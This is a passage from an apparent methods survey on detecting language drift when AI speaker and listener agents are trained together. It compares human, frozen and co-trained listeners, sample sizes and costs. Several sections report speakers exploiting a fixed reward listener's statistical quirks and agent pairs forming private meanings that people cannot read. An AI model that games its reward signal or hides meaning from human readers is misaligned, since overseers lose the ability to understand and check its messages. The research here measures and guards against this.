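Mixing messages from several systems slows this learning. Each reader in Dessì and colleagues' experiment answered 100 questions with captions from three sources in random order, so only about a third of the captions came from the trained captioner. A reader who doesn't know which messages belong together also finds it harder to connect one odd use of "red" with the next. Mixing works less well if one system has a recognisable style. The trained captioner's favourite adjectives, for example, were nearly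 all colours, while people's included "new", "other" and "musical".

Withholding the right answers removes the most direct way for readers to learn the changed meanings, but they can still work them out from context. If a message mentions "a punk on a swing" and only one picture has a swing, the reader will choose that picture, see a child in it, and understand "punk" the next time. It is therefore safer to have many people read a few messages each than to have a few people read hundreds.

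Researchers can also measure how much readers learn by plotting accuracy against the number of messages each reader has already seen from that system. They shuffle the items separately for each reader so that late items aren't harder than early ones. People also get better at the task itself, so researchers plot a second line for human-written messages. If accuracy rises from 80% to 84% on those and from 60% to 75% on the agent's, practice explains about four points of the agent's rise, and the other 11 probably come from learning its code. The early 60% is the better estimate of what a new reader would understand. Chattopadhyay and colleagues similarly plotted their results by game and found that the two agents stayed close in every game but the fifth.

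### Teaching people the language on purpose

Learning by participants makes a test less valid only when the test is meant to measure whether people already understand the messages. Researchers can instead teach people a language and test how well they learn it, which is the human equivalent of training a new listener.

In *Collaborative meaning-making*, a doctoral thesis from Leiden University, Kouwenhoven (2025) describes an experiment in which people learned made-up names, such as "watopo", for pictures. Each picture showed one, two or three copies of a coloured shape. The names had no internal pattern, so nobody could work out the word for "green". After two rounds of study with 15 pictures, people matched names and pictures correctly 47.0% of the time and wrote the right name from memory for only 10.4% of the pictures.

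Participants then used the language with a partner for four rounds, taking turns as speaker and listener. The listener chose among four pictures, so chance was 25%. Pairs of people improved from 51.8% correct in the first round to 79.8% in the last. Other participants played with the language model Llama-3 70B, which had the names and their meanings in its prompt, and these pairs reached 66.2%. The people in these pairs had been told that their partner was human, and nine of the 15 believed it. Success did not differ significantly between those who believed it and those who didn't, but a difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 15.

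Learning the names better does not fully explain the improvement. People soon dropped most of what they had studied, kept a few fragments and invented new words, such as "pufepufe" for two green shapes. The language model's list of names also changed during the game. Success after several rounds therefore measures what the two partners worked out together, and a person who plays with an adaptive agent has become a co-trained listener.

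Kouwenhoven also had pairs of language models play. These pairs developed distinct names for 62.1% of the pictures, compared with 84.1% for pairs of people, so they relied more on the other candidate pictures to work out which one a name meant. The experiment did not have people read the languages that the models developed.

A drift test could combine both approaches. Researchers would fix the speaker and give its messages to two groups of people. One group would read them without examples or feedback. The other would first study some messages with their referents and then read new ones. If only the taught group succeeded, that would suggest the messages had changed meaning rather than lost information, as it does when a listener with a warm start recovers. People should need far less teaching to learn a few swapped English words than to learn 15 arbitrary names.

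### Which readers, and what they already know

A human score applies to the group of readers tested. Dessì and colleagues accepted only workers in the United States with a long record of approved work, and Wright and Suhr tested only English. People who know less English, or who use a word differently, may not understand a message that these readers understand.

Readers' experience with similar systems also matters. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018) reports an informal comparison of two researchers who predicted when a question-answering model would fail. The one who worked on such models was right 80% of the time, and the one who worked on computer vision more generally was right 60% of the time. A comparison of two people is weak evidence, but an agent's developers are a poor choice of reader for its messages. For specialised subjects, the best readers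 know the subject and have never seen the agent's output.

Readers can use general knowledge to choose the right image even when a message uses the wrong words. If a speaker calls a yellow banana red, readers will still choose it if it is the only banana. One of Dessì and colleagues' captions wrongly described a cartoon avatar as a bird, but a reader still found the image because the caption also mentioned a pink nose. Readers can also choose the wrong image when the caption is correct. One human caption mentioned a lake, but the lake was frozen and looked like a white plain, so the reader picked a more typical lake.

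To test a particular word, researchers can build items in which only that word tells readers which picture is correct. For a suspected swap of "red" and "blue", the candidates would be two pictures of the same car, one in each colour. If readers repeatedly choose the wrong car from an agent's messages but the right one from messages written by people, the test has revealed a changed meaning. Pictures that also differed in other ways described in the message would have hidden the change.

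## The same messages read by co-trained, frozen and human listeners

Lazaridou and colleagues gave messages from the same speakers to a co-trained listener, a frozen listener and people to check whether a message that misled one listener misled them all. If it did, the three tests would be interchangeable.

### Three listeners for the same cartoon scenes

The game used Abstract Scenes, a set of about 10,000 cartoon pictures with characters such as Mike and Jenny. Each picture has around six human-written captions. The listener chose between two pictures, so chance accuracy was 50%. There were 1,000 easy pairs and 1,000 difficult ones, in which the pictures were more alike. Every co-trained listener scored at least 87% on the easy pairs, so the difficult pairs are more informative.

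Lazaridou and colleagues trained the frozen listener to tell a target picture from a distractor using human captions of the target. They used a simple rule to select the caption that shared the fewest words with the distractor's captions. After the listener had learned to find the target from these captions, its weights were fixed. Each co-trained listener learned alongside one speaker. People made 400 judgements for each speaker, which gives a sampling error of about two points.

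The speakers differed in how much English they started with and how much of it the reward could change:

- The *code from scratch* began with 100 meaningless symbols and learned only from reward.
- The *captioner* learned from human captions, without any reward. It saw the target but not the distractor.
- *Reward finetuning* trained the captioner further on the listener's choices. One version added a KL penalty, which grows as the speaker's word probabilities move away from those it started with.
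- *Multitask training* rewarded success and taught human captions at the same time, here with a weight of only 0.1 on the captions.
- The two *rerankers* left the captioner's weights alone. They drew 20 captions from it and learned only which one to send. The noisy-channel reranker scores how well a caption fits each picture separately. The product-of-experts reranker compares the caption with a single combined representation of both pictures.

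The table gives accuracy on the difficult pairs. In the last two rows, the messages are human captions of the target, chosen either at random or by the word-overlap rule.

| Speaker | Co-trained listener | Frozen listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code from scratch | 98% | – | 50% |
| Captioner | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| Reward finetuning, no KL penalty | 82% | 63% | 62% |
| Reward finetuning, KL penalty | 79% | 77% | 69% |
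| Multitask training | 94% | 71% | 71% |
| Product-of-experts reranker | 92% | 81% | 81% |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 83% | 84% | 86% |
| Human captions, random | 74% | 72% | 81% |
| Human captions, word-overlap rule | 73% | 82% | 87% |

The code learned from scratch scored highest with its co-trained partner and lowest with people, who could only guess. Co-trained scores were also a poor guide to human accuracy among the speakers that used English. Multitask training scored 11 points higher than the noisy-channel reranker with co-trained listeners, but 15 points lower with people. Across all 13 speakers that used English, including some not shown here, human accuracy had a correlation of −0.19 with co-trained accuracy and 0.84 with frozen accuracy.

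People did best with the speakers whose English the reward could not alter. The noisy-channel reranker came within a point of the human captions chosen by word overlap. When a person chose the caption after seeing both pictures, people reached 97% in a trial of only 50 rounds, so there was still room for improvement.

### Where the frozen listener misses

Lazaridou and colleagues report that the frozen listener was "significantly predictive" of human performance (*p* < 0.005). They split the frozen listener's scores by whether people had succeeded or failed, then compared the averages. The listener tended to give higher scores where people succeeded. However, the *p*-value doesn't measure the size of the difference, and with hundreds of judgements per speaker even a small one would be significant. The test also doesn't show that the listener's accuracy matches people's for any particular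 speaker.

It did not for reward finetuning. These drift scores use the captioner as the starting point, and a positive number means accuracy fell.

| Change from the captioner | Frozen listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reward finetuning, no KL penalty | 10 | 16 |
| Reward finetuning, KL penalty | −4 | 9 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | −11 | −8 |

The frozen listener's scores revealed the collapse of the unpenalised speaker, whose messages were often barely sentences. But the frozen listener did slightly better with the penalised speaker's messages than with the captioner's, while people did nine points worse, a drop about three times the sampling error of the difference. One of the penalised speaker's messages was "mike is sitting on the tent", where "on" was wrong. A wrong preposition would have little effect on a listener that mostly matches the names of objects, but a person might look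 for a picture with Mike on top of a tent.

Scoring the text instead of testing a listener would have led to a different mistake, which is judging that the noisy-channel reranker had drifted when people understood it better than the captioner. Lazaridou and colleagues measured semantic drift by the log probability of a message given the target picture, which averaged −7.7 for the captioner and −8.6 for the reranker. A caption that singles out one picture often mentions something unusual, which lowers its probability.

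How the frozen listener's accuracy compared with people's also depended on who had written the caption. With the nine English speakers that generated their own text, its accuracy was on average within a point of people's. With the four that sent human captions, it was about seven points lower. The agreement on multitask training, at 71% each, is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because a listener that does worse than people on human captions but equally well on machine-generated ones is using information in the machine's messages that people don't.

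A possible source is that the speakers and the listener learned from the same collection of captions and started with the same pretrained image network. A captioner tends to produce phrases that are common in those captions, while people also use words that the listener has rarely seen.

### Private meanings in captions that people wrote

Lazaridou and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment that produced "Mike has a hat". In each, the product-of-experts reranker chose among human captions of the target. One version trained only the reranker, and the other two also trained the networks that process the pictures.

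| Speaker and image parts trained by reward | Co-trained listener | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 88% | 92% | −4 |
| Reranker and speaker's image network | 92% | 90% | +2 |
| Reranker and both image networks | 96% | 88% | +8 |

The difference in the last column is their measure of pragmatic drift. It changed by 12 points, eight because the co-trained listener improved and four because people did worse. If each human score is based on 400 judgements, as in the main experiment, the human decline is about twice its sampling error.

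Every word in "Mike has a hat" kept its ordinary meaning, and the caption was true of both pictures. The speaker and listener had added a meaning to the choice of that caption over the others. Suppose the second option had been "Jenny is smiling", also true of both pictures. The speaker could send the first caption when the target is the darker picture and the second when it is the brighter one. Checking the words against a dictionary would reveal nothing wrong, and a reader who knew what each word meant would still have to guess which picture was the target.

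Such a code needs only one yes-or-no signal to separate two pictures, and a choice among five captions can carry more than two such signals. Training the image networks probably helps because the agents can then adjust which visual features they register, including ones a caption wouldn't normally mention, such as overall brightness.

A simple calculation relates the size of the difference to how often this happens. If a pair uses private meanings on a share *s* of rounds, and people guess on those rounds, then

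difference = *s* × (100% − 50%).

An eight-point difference would correspond to private meanings on 16% of rounds if the co-trained listener and people did equally well on the rest.

The co-trained listener and people probably weren't equally good at reading ordinary captions. With randomly chosen human captions, which can't carry a private signal, the listener scored seven points below people. A pair without any private code should therefore show a negative difference, so even the −4 in the first row could hide some pragmatic drift. However, a trainable image network can also make a listener better at reading ordinary captions. The frozen listener had such a network during its training and reached 82% on the word-overlap captions, while the co-trained listener for the same captions, whose image network stayed fixed, reached 73%. Better vision may therefore explain some of the rise to 96%,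 but it can't explain why people did worse, since it doesn't change the captions.

Lazaridou and colleagues kept the co-trained listener's image network fixed in their main experiment to prevent additional drift. The rerankers' image networks were also fixed, so their good results with people come from a setting that left the agents relatively little to adapt.

Given "Mike has a hat", a frozen listener, too, would probably have to guess the target. Neither its score nor a human's is enough to distinguish a private code from a vague caption. If the co-trained listener also guesses, the message is vague. If the co-trained listener reliably finds the target while the other two guess, it and the speaker have a private way of reading the message.

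### The frozen listener as a source of reward

In the experiments so far, the co-trained listener supplied the reward, so the frozen listener was held out. Lazaridou and colleagues then retrained four of the speakers with rewards from the frozen listener and tested them on people again. Each cell shows accuracy with the co-trained reward, then with the frozen reward.

| Speaker | Frozen listener | People |
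|---|---|---|
| Reward finetuning, KL penalty | 77% → 81% | 69% → 75% |
| Multitask training | 71% → 80% | 71% → 68% |
| Product-of-experts reranker | 81% → 93% | 81% → 86% |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 84% → 88% | 86% → 87% |

The frozen listener's accuracy rose by an average of seven points and people's by two. For multitask training, the listener's accuracy had matched people's exactly but was now 12 points higher, although only the listener's role had changed. Its accuracy was also five points higher with the product-of-experts reranker than with the noisy-channel one, although people understood the two about equally well.

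Wang and colleagues measured this kind of overfitting with held-out machine listeners, while this comparison uses human listeners. The frozen reward still worked better for three of the four speakers, and the multitask speaker's three-point loss is within sampling error. These results fit the assessment in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* that a fixed listener largely prevents semantic drift, though a speaker can learn to exploit the listener's statistical quirks.

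The noisy-channel reranker changed least. It has to choose a caption that it estimates fits one picture better than the other, which may leave less room for captions that work only with a particular listener. The product-of-experts reranker has no such step and can learn to send any caption for any pair of pictures.

### Captions that work for a model but not for people

Machine listeners can understand messages that people don't, even when the speaker hasn't been trained on reward. Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Communication breakdown* with two off-the-shelf models, both kept frozen. The speaker was a version of the captioner ClipCap trained to imitate human captions of everyday photographs. The listener, or retriever, was CLIP.

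Each item had ten frames from the same scene of a video, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time. The human captioners had seen all ten frames and tried to single out the target frame. They might mention that a blue backpack was hardly visible. ClipCap saw only the target frame, and its captions were half as long and often wrong, as in "A person holding a water bottle with a dog in it."

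CLIP nevertheless did better with ClipCap's captions than with human captions, finding the target in 27.9% of all 1,872 items rather than 17.4%. For the human test, Dessì and colleagues used the 522 items that CLIP had got right with ClipCap's captions and 522 that it had got wrong.

| Listener | Human captions | ClipCap's captions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3% | 12.8% |
| CLIP | 16.3% | 50.0% |

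CLIP scores 50.0% only because the sample was chosen to contain equal numbers of its successes and failures. On the full collection, CLIP's accuracy is 27.9% and human accuracy was probably close to 12.8%. Human accuracy could be at most 18.5%, if people failed on every item CLIP got right and succeeded on 25.6% of the others. CLIP's advantage with these captions is therefore about 15 points, and at least nine, not the 37 the table suggests.

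Dessì and colleagues tested whether the captions only helped CLIP rule out frames from a distant part of the scene. When they reduced each item to the target and its two nearest frames, CLIP still reached 48.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for chance. The captions also varied enough to carry such fine distinctions. In 93.7% of the 678 items where the same scene appeared several times with neighbouring frames as targets, ClipCap produced at least two different captions. A person would see only a meaningless change of wording between them.

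The 12.8% accuracy is slightly above chance, so the captions gave people almost no information but did not steer them towards the wrong frame. "Mislead" is therefore too strong a word for this result, which Fried and colleagues cite, along with the experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues, as evidence that captions which work for a machine can mislead people. When a caption mentions a dog and none of the ten frames shows one, the mistake doesn't point people to any particular frame. With more varied distractors, one of which showed a dog, the same mistake could push accuracy below chance.

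ClipCap and CLIP had no opportunity to co-adapt, though a researcher could easily mistake this result for drift because the machine listener understood the speaker and people did not. The likelier explanation is that the two models share cues, because ClipCap uses CLIP's image encoder. Any small difference between two frames that affects the encoder can influence both the caption and the retriever's choice. Dessì and colleagues list this shared encoder as a limitation, along with using a single dataset and a single pair of models. They also say that they don't know how the retriever extracts the information.

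In a 2023 follow-up, Dessì and colleagues provided some evidence on the role of the encoder. They tested several captioners on the same kind of items, with another version of CLIP as the retriever. The retriever found the target with 22.3% of human captions, 28.7% of captions from a ClipCap variant trained on the same photographs as the earlier one, and 24.0% of captions from BLIP, a captioner that doesn't use CLIP's encoder. BLIP's advantage over human captions was much smaller than ClipCap's, as we would expect if ClipCap's advantage came from sharing CLIP's encoder. This is only suggestive, because BLIP differs from ClipCap in other ways, including its training data.

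Reward training based on CLIP's choices also helped ClipCap more than BLIP. On these nearly identical frames, ClipCap's score rose from 28.7% to 34.0%, while BLIP's rose only from 24.0% to 24.7%. On one collection with random photographs as distractors, ClipCap rose from 65.9% to 79.4% and BLIP from 75.1% to 80.8%. Dessì and colleagues take BLIP's improvement as proof that the gains don't depend simply on a shared encoder. That seems right for easy distractors. For nearly identical frames, BLIP's gain is too small to support it, though BLIP also had far less reward training than ClipCap, about 1,200 updates against 24,000.

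### A listener from another model family

Wright and Suhr's experiments show how far a model less closely related to the speaker agrees with people. Qwen2.5-VL was the outside model for speakers trained with Molmo. Its test was stricter than the human one because it had to draw a box that closely matched the right object, while people only had to click inside the object. Qwen's scores therefore can't be compared directly with people's, but the changes in each from the untrained speaker are informative.

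All eight training methods raised Qwen's accuracy, by eight points on average. People's accuracy rose by two points on average, but it fell with three of the methods. Two of these falls are small enough to be noise. The third was about eight points, for the speaker with two-word messages, while Qwen's accuracy with that speaker rose by half a point. The methods still ranked in much the same order for Qwen as for people, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two sets of changes. Qwen's accuracy was a good guide to how the trained speakers compared with each other, but it overstated their improvement over the untrained speaker.

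Some habits that the speakers learned from Molmo would be hard to see in an accuracy score. One speaker put double spaces into 53% of its messages and sometimes inserted spaces within a word. Wright and Suhr suspect that the extra tokens gave the training listener more chances to find the object. The broken words disrupted the speech synthesiser that read the messages aloud to people, who asked to see the written text in 9% of rounds with this speaker, compared with 5% for the untrained one. In fewer than 1% of its messages, another speaker sent bare coordinates, which Molmo had learned to read but people could not use.

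The choice of outside listener can also produce the opposite error. Wright and Suhr considered a third model, CogVLM-Grounding, but rejected it because its accuracy became extremely low as messages grew longer. People understood the two wordiest speakers best, so with CogVLM-Grounding as the held-out listener, the messages that people found clearest might have appeared to have drifted most.

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested people and vision-language models as both speakers and listeners. Its 89 pairs covered all four combinations of human and model, and each pair spent four rounds matching pictures of objects that have no obvious name. The models could not produce and interpret descriptions well enough to communicate as smoothly as people do. Testing every combination helps to show whether a failure comes from the speaker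 or the listener. However, the listeners did not all receive the same messages, because each pair had its own conversation. Both partners could adapt as they went, and a speaker may word things differently for a different partner.

### The direction of each listener's errors

A drift test is meant to show what a person new to the speaker would understand. Each listener can overstate or understate that.

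| Listener | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|
| Co-trained | The pair has private meanings. After multitask training, the listener scored 94% and people 71%. | The listener reads ordinary English badly. With random human captions, it scored 74% and people 81%. |
| Frozen | The speaker has trained against it (80%, people 68%) or shares cues with it (27.9%, people probably about 13%). | People use wording that it can't interpret. With captions for video frames, CLIP scored 16.3% and people 54.3%. |
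| Human | Readers have learned the speaker's habits or can work out the answer from context. | Readers are careless, or the candidates are too hard to tell apart. |

The two kinds of error can cancel, so equal scores from a machine listener and people don't establish that the machine is a good substitute. Human-written messages about the same items provide a correction:

excess = (listener − people, on the speaker's messages) − (listener − people, on human messages).

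With random human captions as the reference, the frozen listener's excess for multitask training is 0 − (−9), or nine points, despite the identical scores of 71%. For reward finetuning with the KL penalty, it is 17 points. A positive excess means that the speaker's messages suit the listener better than they suit people. It doesn't show whether the cause is reward training, a shared encoder or simpler vocabulary. ClipCap, for example, would have shown a large excess without any reward training. Researchers therefore also need the excess for the speaker before joint training.

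The correction relies on people being able to do the task. The readers of the video captions found the right frame only 54.3% of the time with captions written for the purpose, and three of the researchers who tried it scored 52%, 56% and 76%. Most of the difficulty probably comes from the frames, and when people can't solve an item from a good description, a bad one can't lower their accuracy much.

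## How small a change of meaning each test detects, and what it costs

A test that compares overall accuracy before and after joint training can miss a changed word simply because the word is rare. If a share *f* of the messages contain the word, then

overall accuracy = *f* × (accuracy with the word) + (1 − *f*) × (accuracy without it).

Suppose that only this word changes its meaning and that the speaker uses it as often as before. The second term then stays the same, which leaves

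fall in overall accuracy = *f* × (fall in accuracy on messages with the word).

If a word occurs in 2% of messages and accuracy on those messages drops from 90% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.02 × 40, or 0.8 percentage points. With two candidates, 50% is chance, so listeners who used to understand the word are now guessing. This dilution affects both human and machine listeners.

### How many judgements a test needs

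Chance variation can easily produce a difference of 0.8 points, so researchers need to work out in advance how many judgements would reveal a real one. They choose a significance level, which is the risk of reporting a difference where none exists, and a power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the usual formula for two proportions, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, that come from separate samples:

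*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²,

where *n* is the number of judgements in each condition. At the conventional 5% significance and 80% power, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the first factor is 7.85.

The table starts from an overall accuracy of 78%, which people scored with the captioner in the experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues. In every row, accuracy on messages with the changed word falls by 40 percentage points.

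| Share of messages with the changed word | Accuracy before and after | Judgements per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78% → 77.2% | about 43,000 |
| 10% | 78% → 74% | about 1,800 |
| 20% | 78% → 70% | about 470 |
| 100% (items chosen so that the word decides the answer) | 90% → 50% | about 17 |

The 17 in the last row is approximate because the formula assumes that the results follow a normal distribution. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, recommends that assumption for samples of about 30 or more when comparing means. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives 20, and a standard correction for small samples raises this to 25. Even so, 43,000 judgements is about 1,700 times as many as 25.

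Large benchmarks run into the same problem. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluation results, reanalysed the published scores of nine language models on 14,042 questions. Two of the models differed by 0.8 points, and this difference was not significant after a correction for the 36 possible comparisons. (Only total scores were public, so he could not compare the models question by question, which would have been more sensitive.)

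Lazaridou and colleagues collected 400 human judgements per speaker. By the formula, two samples of this size can reliably detect a fall of about 8 to 9 points from a baseline near 80%. The nine-point loss after reward finetuning with a KL penalty is just large enough to detect, but the changes of one to six points after the switch to a frozen reward are too small, so each may be due to chance. A word in 2% of messages could lower the score by at most 2 points, even if every message containing it failed, which is too little to detect reliably with samples of this size.

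Many studies with human readers are smaller still. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, the median human evaluation covers 100 items. With 100 judgements per speaker, a study could reliably detect a fall from 78% only if it were about 18 percentage points or more.

A non-significant result doesn't show that meanings have stayed the same. If two speakers both score 78% on 400 judgements, the 95% confidence interval for their difference extends about 5.7 points either way. A word that appears in 14% of the messages could have lost its meaning without moving the result outside that interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses this with equivalence tests, in which researchers decide beforehand how large a change would matter and conclude that nothing important has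 changed only if the data rule out a change of that size.

### Using the same items and readers more than once

Testing the same items before and after training reduces the number of judgements needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each item, because some items are hard for every speaker and this shared difficulty then cancels out. With right-or-wrong scores and one judgement per item, the required number of items is roughly

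7.85 × (share of items whose outcome changes) / (fall in accuracy)².

A frozen listener gives the same answer every time it reads the same message. In the best case, joint training changes only the messages that contain the changed word, and every changed outcome goes from right to wrong. Then 0.8% of outcomes change, and the test needs about 1,000 items instead of 43,000. But joint training usually changes many other messages too. If 10% of outcomes change in either direction, the test needs about 12,000 items.

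Pairing helps less with human readers because they would remember an item they had already seen, so different people have to read the two versions.

Repeated judgements have the opposite effect when an analysis treats them as independent. If ten people read the same confusing message, they will tend to make the same mistake, and ten messages read by one person share that person's carelessness. Naqvi and colleagues give the standard adjustment, called the design effect:

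design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*,

where *m* is the number of judgements in each group (per reader or per message) and *r* is the correlation between judgements in the same group. Dividing the number of judgements by the design effect gives the number of independent judgements they are worth.

Suppose that eight readers each make 50 of the 400 judgements for one speaker, and another eight do the same for the other speaker. A correlation of only 0.05 between judgements by the same reader gives a design effect of 3.45, so the 400 judgements give as much information as about 116 independent ones. The smallest fall the test can reliably detect is then about 17 points instead of about 9. If every reader instead judges messages from both speakers, most of the differences between readers cancel out.

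The correlation between judgements of the same message is probably much higher. Wright and Suhr's three listeners agreed on 77.4% of items. If agreement means that all three were right or all three were wrong, and individual accuracy was about 80%, the correlation was about 0.5. Three judgements of one message therefore gave about as much information as one and a half independent judgements. Adding messages is usually a better use of money than adding readers per message. In Miller's example with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Using ten times as many questions, with one answer each, would lower it to 4.2.

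Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, estimated the effect of ignoring the fact that the same readers rated several items. They used online comments rated in batches of 20, with the same people rating every comment in a batch, and simulated a comparison between two models, one of them deliberately made worse. In the simulation, 500 ratings appeared to be enough for a significant difference in accuracy when the batches were ignored, but 2,500 were needed when the batches were kept together. The ratings were of toxicity, on which people differ more than on which picture a message describes, so the effect may be smaller in a comprehension test.

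### Items on which one word decides the answer

The most effective way to avoid dilution is to use decisive items, like the two pictures of the same car in different colours, on which only the suspected word identifies the referent. To test "red", researchers can proceed as follows:

1. Take a picture of a red object, such as a car, and make copies that differ only in the colour of the car. A program like ShapeWorld can generate such sets directly.
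2. Include the colour that the word may now stand for. If "red" has come to mean blue, a green car and a yellow car won't reveal it.
3. Use each colour as the referent equally often, and shuffle the positions of the pictures.
4. Let the speaker write its own messages, and keep those that contain the word and no other clue to the colour.
5. Have people write messages for the same items as a control.

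Researchers should set in advance the rule for which messages to keep, and report how many they discarded. If the speaker now avoids "red" or always adds a second clue, the messages they keep are not typical of what it writes.

Decisive items should be easy for anyone who knows the word, because the candidates have only one difference, and it is obvious. The video frames that Dessì and colleagues used in 2022 also looked alike, but they differed in small details that even good human captions often failed to convey.

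Such items can also show what kind of change occurred. The table below assumes that readers choose correctly 90% of the time when "red" has its ordinary meaning, and that their mistakes are spread evenly over the other candidates. The referent is whatever the speaker meant by "red".

| What has happened to "red" | Accuracy with 2 candidates | Accuracy with 4 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| It still means red | 90% | 90% |
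| It no longer conveys a colour, so readers guess | 50% | 25% |
| It has swapped meanings with "blue" | 10% | about 3% |

A reader who guesses will score around chance. Accuracy well below chance, like the literal reader's 0% in the two-button game, is good evidence of a swapped meaning, because readers can only be wrong that consistently if the word reliably points them to the wrong item.

This evidence takes few judgements to collect. With two candidates and 12 independent items, someone who guesses gets two or fewer right only 1.9% of the time, while a reader of the swapped word gets two or fewer right 89% of the time. Two candidates give the widest gap in accuracy between guessing and a swap, 40 percentage points compared with about 22 for four candidates. Four candidates are better for finding out what the word now means, because the wrong answers cluster on one of the three distractors.

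Average accuracy at chance level can result from a more specific change in meaning. If the speaker now uses "red" for both red and blue cars, readers will usually choose the red car in both cases. They will be right 90% of the time when the speaker means the red car and 10% when the speaker means the blue one, which averages 50% if both colours are equally common. The same average results if "red" keeps its meaning for cars but means blue for hats. Researchers can find such patterns by calculating accuracy separately for each colour and type of object.

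Planting a known change is a good way to check whether the whole procedure works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes two controls that would suit a drift test: a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no change, and a positive control with a known effect. For word meanings, researchers could swap "red" and "blue" in some of the starting speaker's messages and see how large that share must be before the test detects the change. This measures how sensitive a particular listener is on particular items, without relying on the assumptions behind the formula.

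### A table of words and actions in MiniRTS

Jacob and colleagues made a word-by-word check of this kind in the strategy game MiniRTS. They sampled orders at random from an instructor and gave them to the single-instructor and multitask executors. They kept only the orders that combined a verb such as "build" or "train" with a unit's name, and only the cases in which the executor produced a unit. For each named unit, they calculated how often the executor built each type of unit.

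The results form a table of units named against units built, so an executor that always built the named unit would have all of its probability on the diagonal. Summed over all the unit names, the off-diagonal probabilities were 2.98 for the executor trained with one instructor and 1.98 for the one with multitask training. If the table covers six units (the peasant and the five types of fighter), the executors built the wrong unit about 50% and 33% of the time on average.

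Some words changed more than others, and "swordman" drifted towards "spearman". Jacob and colleagues suggest this happened because the spearman is slightly stronger overall under the game's rules, so an executor that misread "swordman" as "spearman" got a better army, and training reinforced the mistake. The win rate can't reveal such a change, because the misreading helps to win games.

Jacob and colleagues don't report a baseline total for the executor that had only imitated people, so neither of the two totals can be read as a drift score. People also disobey orders, and an executor trained on their games may have learned to do so. Some of the random orders may also have made little sense at that point in the game. An executor that was ordered to build a dragon when it needed archers may have understood the word and built archers anyway. The comparison between the two executors is more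 reliable than either total, since both faced the same kind of orders, but better obedience would lower the total just as a more stable vocabulary would.

Researchers can make the same table for any reference game by listing the words in the messages against the properties of the items the listener chose. But if none of 500 words has changed, separate tests at the 5% level will flag about 25 of them by chance. Chandrahas's library includes two standard corrections. Holm's method limits the risk of even one false alarm, while the Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the words it flags. Benjamini–Hochberg is usually enough for a first scan if people then check the flagged words.

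The stricter correction requires fewer extra items than one might expect. Detecting a fall from 90% to 50% in any one of 500 words takes about 60 decisive items per word and condition, compared with 25 for a single word. The total is 60,000 judgements, which is practical for a machine listener but expensive with people.

### What the judgements cost

An existing frozen listener takes very little computing to run. Dessì and colleagues used a pretrained captioner and retriever without further training, and describe the computing needed as negligible. Researchers are likely to run out of test items before they run out of computing. Lazaridou and colleagues had only 1,000 difficult pairs of pictures, and having a listener reread those pairs 43 times would not replace testing it on 43,000 different ones.

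Reading more messages reduces random error but not systematic error. For example, the frozen listener scored higher with the KL-penalised speaker than with the captioner, although people did worse, and more messages would not have corrected that. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) shows that even with a perfect, unbiased annotator, the average of a few judgements varies too much to be reliable. An automatic metric can then be the better choice despite its bias, but only if the bias is small compared with the change that researchers are looking for.

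A new listener takes more computation than a frozen one because it needs its own training run for each version of the speaker. Averaging 30 listeners, as Li and Bowling did, takes 60 runs to compare a speaker before and after joint training. This is practical with small networks. The runs are also simpler than the training that produced the speaker, because the listener learns from stored messages and doesn't play the game. For comparison, Jacob and colleagues needed about 70 hours on one V100 graphics processor to train an instructor and executor with about five million parameters between them. With a large language model as the listener, 60 runs could require a lot of computation, so researchers may have to use only a few copies that start from human-language weights.

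Most of the cost of using human readers is paying them. In their 2022 test, Dessì and colleagues paid each of 36 participants $12.50 for 58 judgements and five control questions, which took about 20 minutes. That comes to $450 for 2,088 judgements, or about $0.22 each. They discarded six participants' data and collected it again. If they paid those six too, the cost was about $0.25 per judgement, before any fees to the recruitment platform.

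These are 2022 prices, and the pay was fairly generous at $37.50 an hour, so the time per judgement is probably a better basis for planning. Each usable judgement took about 21 seconds, including time on control questions, and would cost about nine cents at $15 an hour. The following table uses the higher figure of $0.22 and counts the judgements for both conditions.

| Test with people | Judgements | Payment |
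|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, changed word in 2% of messages | about 85,000 | about $18,400 |
| Overall accuracy, 400 judgements per speaker | 800 | about $170 |
| One suspected word, 25 decisive items per condition | 50 | about $11 |
| Ten suspected words, 40 decisive items each per condition | 800 | about $170 |

The number of items in the last row includes a correction for testing ten words. For the same $170, researchers can detect either a fall of 8 to 9 points in overall accuracy or a loss of meaning in any of ten words they already suspect. The decisive items also take time to build, and that time could easily cost more than paying the readers.

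### Choosing an order for the tests

| Test | Sensitivity | Cost | Resistance to co-adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen listener | Can detect small changes because it can read many messages, but misses those that it can't interpret | Very low per message | Good while it stays held out, but poor once it supplies reward or selects checkpoints |
| New listener | Detects lost information and inconsistent use, but detects a consistent swap only if it starts from human-language weights | One training run per listener and speaker version | Good for a speaker that is already fixed, though its code may suit all networks of that design |
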